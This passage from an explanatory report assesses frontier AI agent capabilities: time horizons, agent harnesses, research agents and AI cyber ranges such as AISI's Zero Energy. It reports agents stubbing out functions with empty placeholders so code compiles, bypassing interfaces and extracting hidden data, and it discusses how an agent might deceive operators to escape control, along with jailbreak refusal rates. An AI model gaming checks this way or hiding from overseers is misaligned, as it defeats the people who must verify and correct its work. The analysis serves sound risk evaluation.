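| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
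| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 29 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 4 minutes |

On this curve, a model that can do two days' work half the time can be trusted with only four minutes' work if it has to be right 99 times in 100. The last two rows are just an illustration, though they seem to support Marcus. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The data therefore give little reason to think that a model's success rate climbs from 95% to 99% as tasks shrink from 29 minutes to 4, and the true 99% horizon could be very different.

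METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a fault, even a perfect model could score no more than 99%.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with this last group. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success and failures do no harm, at least one of seven attempts will succeed 99% of the time.

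How much Marcus's objection matters for existential risk therefore depends on whether the agent can fail and try again. An attacker who can try a thousand computers needs to break into only one, so it can succeed even if most of its attempts fail. An agent hiding from its operators has to succeed every time. If it has a 99% chance of avoiding detection on each of 100 separate occasions, its chance of avoiding detection on all of them is about 37%. Unreliable planning is thus better protection against a long deception than against attacks that are easy to repeat.

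Marcus's case is stronger for ordinary work, where conditions are messier than in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam uses records from inside AI companies to estimate how long a real task can be before agents fall below 80% success. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He concludes that the best-known charts badly mislead people about what AI can do.

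Part of the gap arises because the two sides measure different people's time. METR's testers were new to each task, and someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. Naam says the difference could be as much as tenfold. He also compares real records with an extrapolation from a general capability score, because METR had not measured all the models concerned. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In one comparison, human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests.

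The companies' records also show improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. The range is probably wider outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

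Even at OpenAI's success rates, agents now regularly complete real research tasks that would take a skilled person half a day. This is sustained planning, but it falls well short of working reliably on their own for a week.

### Unfamiliar settings

Unlike METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions, the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, come with none. They are small turn-based games in which the player has to work out what the objects do by trying things, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. About 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle-solving ability, tried the games, and people can solve every one.

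ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores for the model, 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses features OpenAI designed.

The difference is mainly in memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the history when it gets long. This helped more than extra reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

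Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with the 62.7% that Astra scored using the same harness, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% is more informative for judging risk, however, because people who deploy agents don't have to use the standard harness, and most will choose whichever one works best.

In the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, because it thought an AI would have to explore much more before it knew what to do.

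In a further test, Astra could write and run its own code, and its programs show some of the planning directly. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for the combat rules and the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what had happened. The human players had no such tools, so this run cannot be used to judge whether Astra is better than people. But it is hard to describe what Astra did without calling it planning, and it is unlikely to have used a memorised plan, because the rules were unfamiliar.

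The games are much simpler than the real world. The same action in the same position always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says its benchmark does not represent the complexity of real life, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

METR's November update included some tasks with no clear measure of success. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use, which meant deciding what was worth measuring and how. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a proponent of the "normal technology" view, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

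This weakness matters because a strategy for escaping human control would involve many such decisions. An agent would have to judge whom it could deceive, how long it could wait and how a government might respond, usually without a quick way to check whether it was right. Skill at games with fixed rules is weak evidence that a model can make these judgments.

This weakness may not last, though. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", although its designs were not good enough to use. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

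## Judging what AI agents can do with tools

A language model only produces text, so its plans have no effect until a person or a program carries them out. What it can do in the world depends on the software that turns its text into actions.

### How the agent loop works

Suppose a library asks an agent to find the broken links on its website, which has 3,000 pages. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model writes a command, such as one that lists the site's pages.
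2. The harness runs the command on a real computer.
3. The output, a list of 3,000 addresses, goes back to the model as text.
4. The model reads the list and chooses the next command, perhaps one that opens the first page and tries every link.

The loop ends when the model signals that the job is finished, a program crashes or the agent reaches its step limit. Desktop agents work the same way, except that the model receives a screenshot and outputs a mouse movement or a key press, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes.

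A better harness lets the same model do more of the library's job, for example by improving its memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and 3,000 pages will not fit. Harnesses used to summarise the session whenever space ran out, and each summary could lose a detail, such as which links had failed only because a server was slow. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can now keep notes as it works and search the earlier parts of a session.

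Ten agents working in parallel can check a website's 3,000 pages in about a tenth of the time one agent would take, because no page depends on another. They would help much less with redesigning the website, where each decision affects the rest.

The harness can also try again after a failure. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to only 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts had an independent 56% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks, so Sol must mostly have failed the same ones each time. Retries also require a way to recognise the attempt that worked, which is easy when the task is to find a link that opens.

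The harness changes scores on tests other than ARC-AGI-3, though not always by as much. On version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents work by typing commands, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% with OpenAI's harness and 78.2% with one from the test's developers.

### Partial credit and finished tasks

In June 2026 the research group XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of 108 long tasks on a full desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's rules, find the receipts in an email account, match them to bank charges and revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through.

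Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the agent gets a score s between 0 and 1 for how many it satisfies. There are two ways to combine the scores from N tasks, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out as formulas:

Partial score = 100 × (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>N</sub>) / N

Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that scores 1, 0.8 and 0.4 on three tasks has a partial score of 73%, but its binary score is 33% because it finished only one task.

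The best binary score in June was 20.6%, and in September OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These numbers measure different things, so they don't show that agents went from finishing a fifth of the tasks to finishing nearly three-quarters in one summer.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 20.6% | 72.6% |
| What it measures | Tasks finished in full | Average credit per task |
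| Tasks | All 108 | The 82 that work offline |
| Version of the test | June | August |
| Who ran it | XLANG Lab | OpenAI |

The closest comparison for Astra's 72.6% is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, although the tasks still differ. OpenAI's announcement gives no binary score for Astra, but a system with a similar partial score offers a rough idea of it. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, reports a partial score of 73.0% and a binary score of 28.25% for a system it built, according to Steel (2026), which collects such results. Astra's binary score could be well above or below 28.25%, because agents differ in how often they finish the tasks they make progress on. In June, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but finished 13.0% of the tasks, compared with 18.2% for Opus.

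Even two partial scores may not be comparable. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra with 77.9%, but OpenAI points out that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. The safest comparison is between models that OpenAI ran on the same 82 tasks. On those tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75.

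The right score depends on what someone wants to know. An employer needs the binary score, since an expense claim with one wrong field will probably be sent back. The partial score can be more relevant for judging danger, because an intruder who copies half of a hospital's records has already done serious harm.

XLANG Lab also found that the agents forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they could have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They rarely had trouble with clicking or writing code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes. No model in the comparison finished any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes. Some failures came from the agent loop itself. In one task, a pop-up drifts around a hotel-booking page, and by the time the harness clicks, the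 close button has moved.

When stuck, the agents often resorted to workarounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface they were supposed to use in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent published a project without noticing that the files contained a secret access key. These models are now several releases old, and OpenAI reports that Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases on its internal test of computer-use safety, compared with 22.0% for Sol. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test and graded its own model.

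Terminal-Bench 4.0 is simpler to interpret because it gives no partial credit. It has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, each with tests that the agent's solution must pass. The agent gets up to eight hours. In OpenAI's table, Astra solves 57.9% of the tasks, Fable 5.1 55.8% and Sol 37.3%.

These percentages depend on the version of the benchmark as well as the agent's skill. For version 4.0, the developers repaired 19 tasks, allowed more time and removed eight tasks, two of them because every leading model solved them in all five attempts. Sol scored 34.4% on version 3.0 and about three points higher on version 4.0, although the model had not changed. The developers warn against comparing agents across versions without rerunning them. If a benchmark keeps dropping its easiest tasks, scores can stay flat while agents improve.

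### A rewritten program and two rejected papers

Benchmarks are built for testing, so it helps to look at work that somebody wanted done. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its co-founder Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. The translation took 11 days and used about 50 agent workflows, with one engineer supervising.

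Agents wrote a first draft of the whole program in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner writes in his account for Bun that "absolutely none of it worked yet". Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked on the errors at the same time. For each change, one copy wrote the code, two looked for bugs and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change, without the first copy's reasons for it, so those reasons could not influence their review.

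The project succeeded largely because Bun already had a thorough set of tests. They contain a million assertions, which are statements about what the program should do, and they work on both the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. On the eleventh day, the new version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

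Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files, and then watched the agents for most of the 11 days. Early on, the agents kept undoing one another's work, so he had to restrict which commands they could use. Later he asked them to make the code compile, which means getting the computer to accept it as valid. Some did this by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders that would compile but do nothing. He noticed and told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

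Sumner's employer sells Claude, but outsiders can check this claim. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it was already running the Rust version of Bun, which was then available only in Bun's test channel.

Translating a program is an unusual project, however, because the old program defines what the new one should do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended research instead. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were still unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. They asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to powerful processors. The goal was a paper good enough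 for a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The papers were still bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small and unconvincing experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, whose criticisms largely matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of the money unspent.

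People stepped in three times: to work around a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for clearer writing. In doing so, they did not tell the agents how to answer the research questions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. But when the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, it failed in most of the same ways, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. The result is good evidence about mid-2026 agents but weaker evidence about those released since, which may do better.

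### Five questions to ask about a claim

The two projects used similar models and ended very differently, so "an agent did it" tells a reader very little. Five questions get at what was actually achieved:

1. Who set the goal, and who divided it into steps?
2. Who checked the result?
3. How often did a person step in?
4. If there was partial credit, how many tasks did the agent finish?
5. Did the task come with an automatic check?

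OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" is a good claim to apply them to. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had reached this goal "according to its own metrics".

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its agents now put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, but OpenAI says people still choose its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

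An AI classifier checked the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Open-ended work is probably overrepresented among those tasks, since it is harder to tell whether an exploratory analysis succeeded than whether a program runs. The published success rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole.

OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 18% without help. The figure does not show how much of the work people did, because an intervention could be a one-line clarification or an hour of repairs. But a success rate that counts these tasks can leave out the human contribution, much as a partial score can leave out the unfinished steps.

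Many research tasks come with a check. Code runs or crashes, and a model's test score goes up or down. Deciding which experiment is worth running has no such check, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were worst at such decisions.

OpenAI's claim holds up fairly well against the questions because the company promised only an AI intern. The claim is not evidence that agents can do research on their own.

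### From checkable tasks to open-ended action

Success at checkable software tasks shows that agents can carry out hundreds of steps, recover from most technical errors and make good use of the computers they can access. When their work can be checked, agents can also make up for being unreliable by working in large numbers. Sumner's agents wrote a lot of broken code, but this mattered little because the tests kept finding the faults.

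This works only if mistakes are easy to undo. Testers can reset a simulated computer, and Sumner could discard a bad change. But an agent that sends a deceptive email to the wrong person cannot unsend it, and the recipient may warn others. Many of the steps an agent would need to take to gain lasting power are also hard to undo, and the agent could not quickly check whether they had worked. Passing Terminal-Bench is therefore as weak a guide to whether an agent could carry out those steps as winning ARC-AGI-3's games.

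However, success at some harmful tasks can be checked quickly and reliably. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, and can often try again. Skill at ordinary software work should therefore carry over to hacking better than to politics or persuasion.

People can also supply the judgement that agents lack. A criminal who uses an agent can choose the target, check the results and step in when the agent gets stuck, as Sumner did with Bun. The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found therefore offer little protection against misuse by competent people. They are a much bigger obstacle to loss of control, because an agent acting against its operators would have to notice by itself that its approach was failing and find a better one.

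## Judging cyber capability from controlled tests

Because success at hacking is usually easy to check, testers can give several models the same target, reset it after every run and count how often each model gets in. A real break-in happens once, and investigators have to work out afterwards what the AI did and how much a person helped. But a test target is never quite like a real organisation, so a score means little without a description of the test conditions.

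Four kinds of test cover progressively more of a real attack:

1. *Solving a puzzle.* The tester hides a short piece of text in a deliberately weak program, and the model has to get it out. Security students practise on the same puzzles, which they call "capture the flag".
2. *Exploiting a known flaw.* An *exploit* is a program or an input that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. The tester points out the flaw, and the model has to produce the exploit.
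3. *Finding a zero-day.* A *zero-day* is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. The tester cannot point it out, and there may be nothing to find.
4. *Crossing a cyber range.* A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The model has to work its way from machine to machine until it reaches a goal.

### Puzzles and known flaws

The puzzles are now almost too easy for the best models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, grades its tasks from beginner to expert. Models succeeded at under 9% of the apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the ministry responsible for the institute. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. By April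 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could solve 73% of the expert-level puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

However, a puzzle always has a solution and usually requires one skill at a time. An attacker in a real network has to combine dozens of steps without knowing in advance which are possible.

ExploitBench tests the second skill on the list, developing a complete exploit when given a vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

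OpenAI did not fully trust this score. The flaws in the benchmark were already public, so the model might have read about them during training. The company therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, all of which had become public between June and August 2026. On the newer set Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a company blog post. (39% of 20 is 7.8, so the figure presumably averages repeated attempts.)

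Astra's score may have dropped from 100% to 39% partly because it could not rely on memory for the newer flaws, but those flaws may also be harder to exploit. Either way, 39% is the better guide to what Astra could do with a flaw that became public last month. Of the known flaws, recent ones matter most to attackers because many computers have not yet been patched.

In one exploit, Astra went outside the newer set of flaws and used two that nobody had reported before. OpenAI is now disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

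### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

OpenAI also had experts assess Astra against a browser and an operating system that were *hardened*, or given stronger protections against attack. The model found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an exploit that could run commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a single file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

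These are serious results, but they come from OpenAI, which developed the model and chose the targets. The company does not say how much the experts contributed, so, as with its research intern, it is hard to judge how much the model did on its own.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on its own benchmark but in cooperation with OpenAI, so its results are only a partly independent check. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model an objective that Irregular can verify, but no planted flaw or marked route, so the model may need to find a zero-day or a new way to use a known flaw. Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

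| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are a poor guide to how these models perform, at least in the middle of the scale. A model that fails a medium challenge may still solve a hard one. The predictions were more reliable at the top of the scale, where neither model solved any of the elite challenges. Infobae reported a similar limit for the GPT-6.2 models in November.

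The number of zero-days Astra found is only a rough measure of danger, because the flaws vary greatly in importance. The most serious was in the latest version of a widely used open-source database. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable server over a network could run commands on it and read its data. Another was in the JavaScript engine of a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attack would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. A third let a phone app with permission to read text messages also alter or delete them.

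Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although its attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", OpenAI's experts may account for the difference, or Irregular's best-protected targets may have been harder to attack. We cannot tell from the published results.

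### The Last Ones and its limits

A zero-day gets an attacker into one program or machine, but an organisation has many machines, and an intruder usually doesn't reach the valuable ones first.

AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18.

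A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten runs are too few to prove much. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance in more than a third of comparisons. Results from Cooling Tower, an AISI range that simulates an industrial control system, are better evidence of progress. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial equipment, while the later version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs.

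A simple model helps to explain why scores on a long range can rise so quickly. Suppose that the steps are equally hard and that a model has a chance q of getting through each one. Its chance of finishing all 32 is then

P = q<sup>32</sup>

A model needs a per-step success rate, q, of about 96.3% to finish 30% of runs and about 98.4% to finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of complete takeovers. Real steps are not equally hard, but the same effect makes it risky to be reassured when a model gets most of the way through an attack and then fails.

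Mythos Preview also did better the more text it could process, up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some of its failures may therefore have been due to the token limit.

However, The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

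Researchers at Fudan University in China published a more demanding test, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), that anyone can rerun. It divides an attack into two parts. In the first, a model receives only a website's address and has to find and exploit the site's flaws. This part covers 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. In the second, the model starts from an entry point and tries to spread through simulated company networks, which contain 156 machines in total. Some of these networks have antivirus software or *honeypots*, decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them.

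GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, the best of the six systems, solved 16.1% of the website tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, such as which pages were vulnerable, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. This suggests that part of its difficulty lay in finding the flaws, though it still failed at most of the tasks with that help.

The same GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The Fudan team's systems missed hidden parts of websites, stopped partway through long attacks, got different results from run to run and were caught by honeypots. They also did some things the team had not planned for, including finding a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular program, and changing their attacks to get past a machine's defences. Liu and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot reliably carry out an attack from start to finish.

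That conclusion describes models older than GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from tests on a much harder range, *Zero Energy*, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on the range with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

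Zero Energy has much stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, has no planted attack route. A model that searches thoroughly will eventually find a planted route. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reports that the models found attack paths the institute had not intentionally placed there.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range's network, based on AISI's technical report. The network has three separate zones for corporate offices, network management, and research and development, each with its own system of accounts and permissions. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines run protective software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic.

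The models started with a computer connected to the network but no account on that network. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research zone. To prove they had it, they had to produce the *hash* of the main administrator's password, a scrambled version that the system stores in place of the password. AISI told them only the goal.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
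|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of running the model | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

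GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, but a rate much below 78% is unlikely. Astra's result is far stronger than Mythos Preview's 3 of 10 on an easier network.

The models' methods matter as much as their success rate. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They also combined what they had learned on different machines and drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It is some of the best evidence that the planning ability in ARC-AGI-3's small games carries over to practical problems, at least when the goal is clear.

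AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The designers knew the network better than anyone and had no product to promote, so their surprise is some evidence of the model's hacking ability.

The low cost matters because attackers can choose among many targets. Suppose each attempt costs $168 and only 1 in 100 succeeds against a real network. An attacker would then spend about $16,800 for each network compromised, which is little compared with the ransom a criminal can demand from a large company. The 1 in 100 rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate and the test conditions make it hard to guess.

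### How the conditions affected the result

The most important flaw in the test was a mistake in a router's setup, which let the models reach internal services from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The mistake made the range easier, and it means the runs are not evidence that either model could have broken in from outside.

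The result still has some value, because the models had no login details and because human attackers often get their first foothold by tricking an employee or buying a stolen password, which takes less technical skill than the steps that followed in Zero Energy. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test models starting both outside and inside it.

The task was also easier because there were no human defenders. Automated protection ran on the machines, but nobody was watching for signs of an attack or able to disconnect a compromised machine. Other tests suggest that a good security team would make an attack much harder. On Irregular's set of 22 short tasks, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Astra was apparently no better at staying hidden, even though the skills needed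 to break in had improved, but this is one small set of tasks.

A security team also has to be at work to stop an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would fit between Friday evening and Monday morning, and its fastest run would fit into a single night. A company whose security staff work only office hours therefore has much less protection than one that monitors its network all the time.

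Zero Energy also lacked some of the usual technical protections. AISI had turned off a group of Windows features that did not work well on simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets apart from the rest of the system, so turning it off may have helped the models, whose goal was to obtain a login secret. The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both conditions made Zero Energy weaker than the best-run real networks, although many organisations take longer than two months to install updates.

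The goal was also narrow, since the models only had to produce one administrator's password hash. An attacker with administrative control has done much of the technical work needed to steal a company's research, demand a ransom or stay in the network for a year, but some of the remaining steps aren't technical, such as negotiating with the victim over a ransom. The goal was clearly defined too, and agents perform best on tasks with clearly defined goals.

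The unusual network could have made the task easier or harder. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on outside cloud services to manage accounts and provide security. A cloud provider may defend those services better than a typical company could. But Zero Energy also lacked the real users and forgotten old machines that attackers exploit on most corporate networks. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

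How much it matters that the safeguards were off depends on who might use the model. The result overstates what an ordinary subscriber could do, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring provide further protection. However, DSIT says that every system AISI had tested by the time of its 2025 report remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

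Testing a model with its safeguards off is realistic for the case where someone steals a copy. It is also the right condition for judging loss of control, which means judging what the system could do if it were working against its developer and the developer's protections had failed.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the models could not look up new research or download tools. AISI also says that a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. In a post that Engadget quotes, AISI says the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". A range that a model solves every time can show only the minimum the model can do, much as METR's longest tasks could no longer show the best models' limits.

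The caveats that lower the result mostly concern the defender, such as whether anyone is watching and how well the machines are maintained, while those that raise it mostly concern the attacker. Taking both into account, AISI's finding is that GPT-6.2 Astra can take control of the most sensitive part of a small, well-configured network in less than a day, for less than the price of a cheap phone, if its safeguards are off, it is already inside the network and nobody is watching. In April no model was known to do anything close to this.

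### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI gives its most serious cyber rating, "Critical", to any model that meets at least one of two conditions. In plainer words than the company's own, they are:

- The model can find zero-days of every level of severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working exploits, with no human intervention.
- The model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, when all it has been told is the general goal.

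GPT-5.6 Sol was at "High", the level below "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and on 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive that rating.

The evidence for the first condition is good but incomplete. Astra found zero-days in a hardened browser, a hardened operating system and several other products, but the condition refers to "many" systems, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy fits the second condition more closely, because the models received only a goal, had no planted route to find, and developed their own techniques. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. AISI's support matters because OpenAI has mixed motives. The rating obliges the company to add safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it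 also advertises how powerful the product is.

Both conditions depend heavily on the meaning of "hardened", which has no agreed threshold. Astra clearly qualifies if the word means better protected than the average company, but nobody has shown that it qualifies if the word means as well protected as a nuclear command system or an intelligence agency's internal network.

The name "Critical" can also mislead readers. The rating describes what a model could do without safeguards, so OpenAI can release a Critical model once it believes the safeguards are strong enough, as it did with Astra. And the threshold concerns severe harm from cyberattacks, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

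### How the NCSC reads the result

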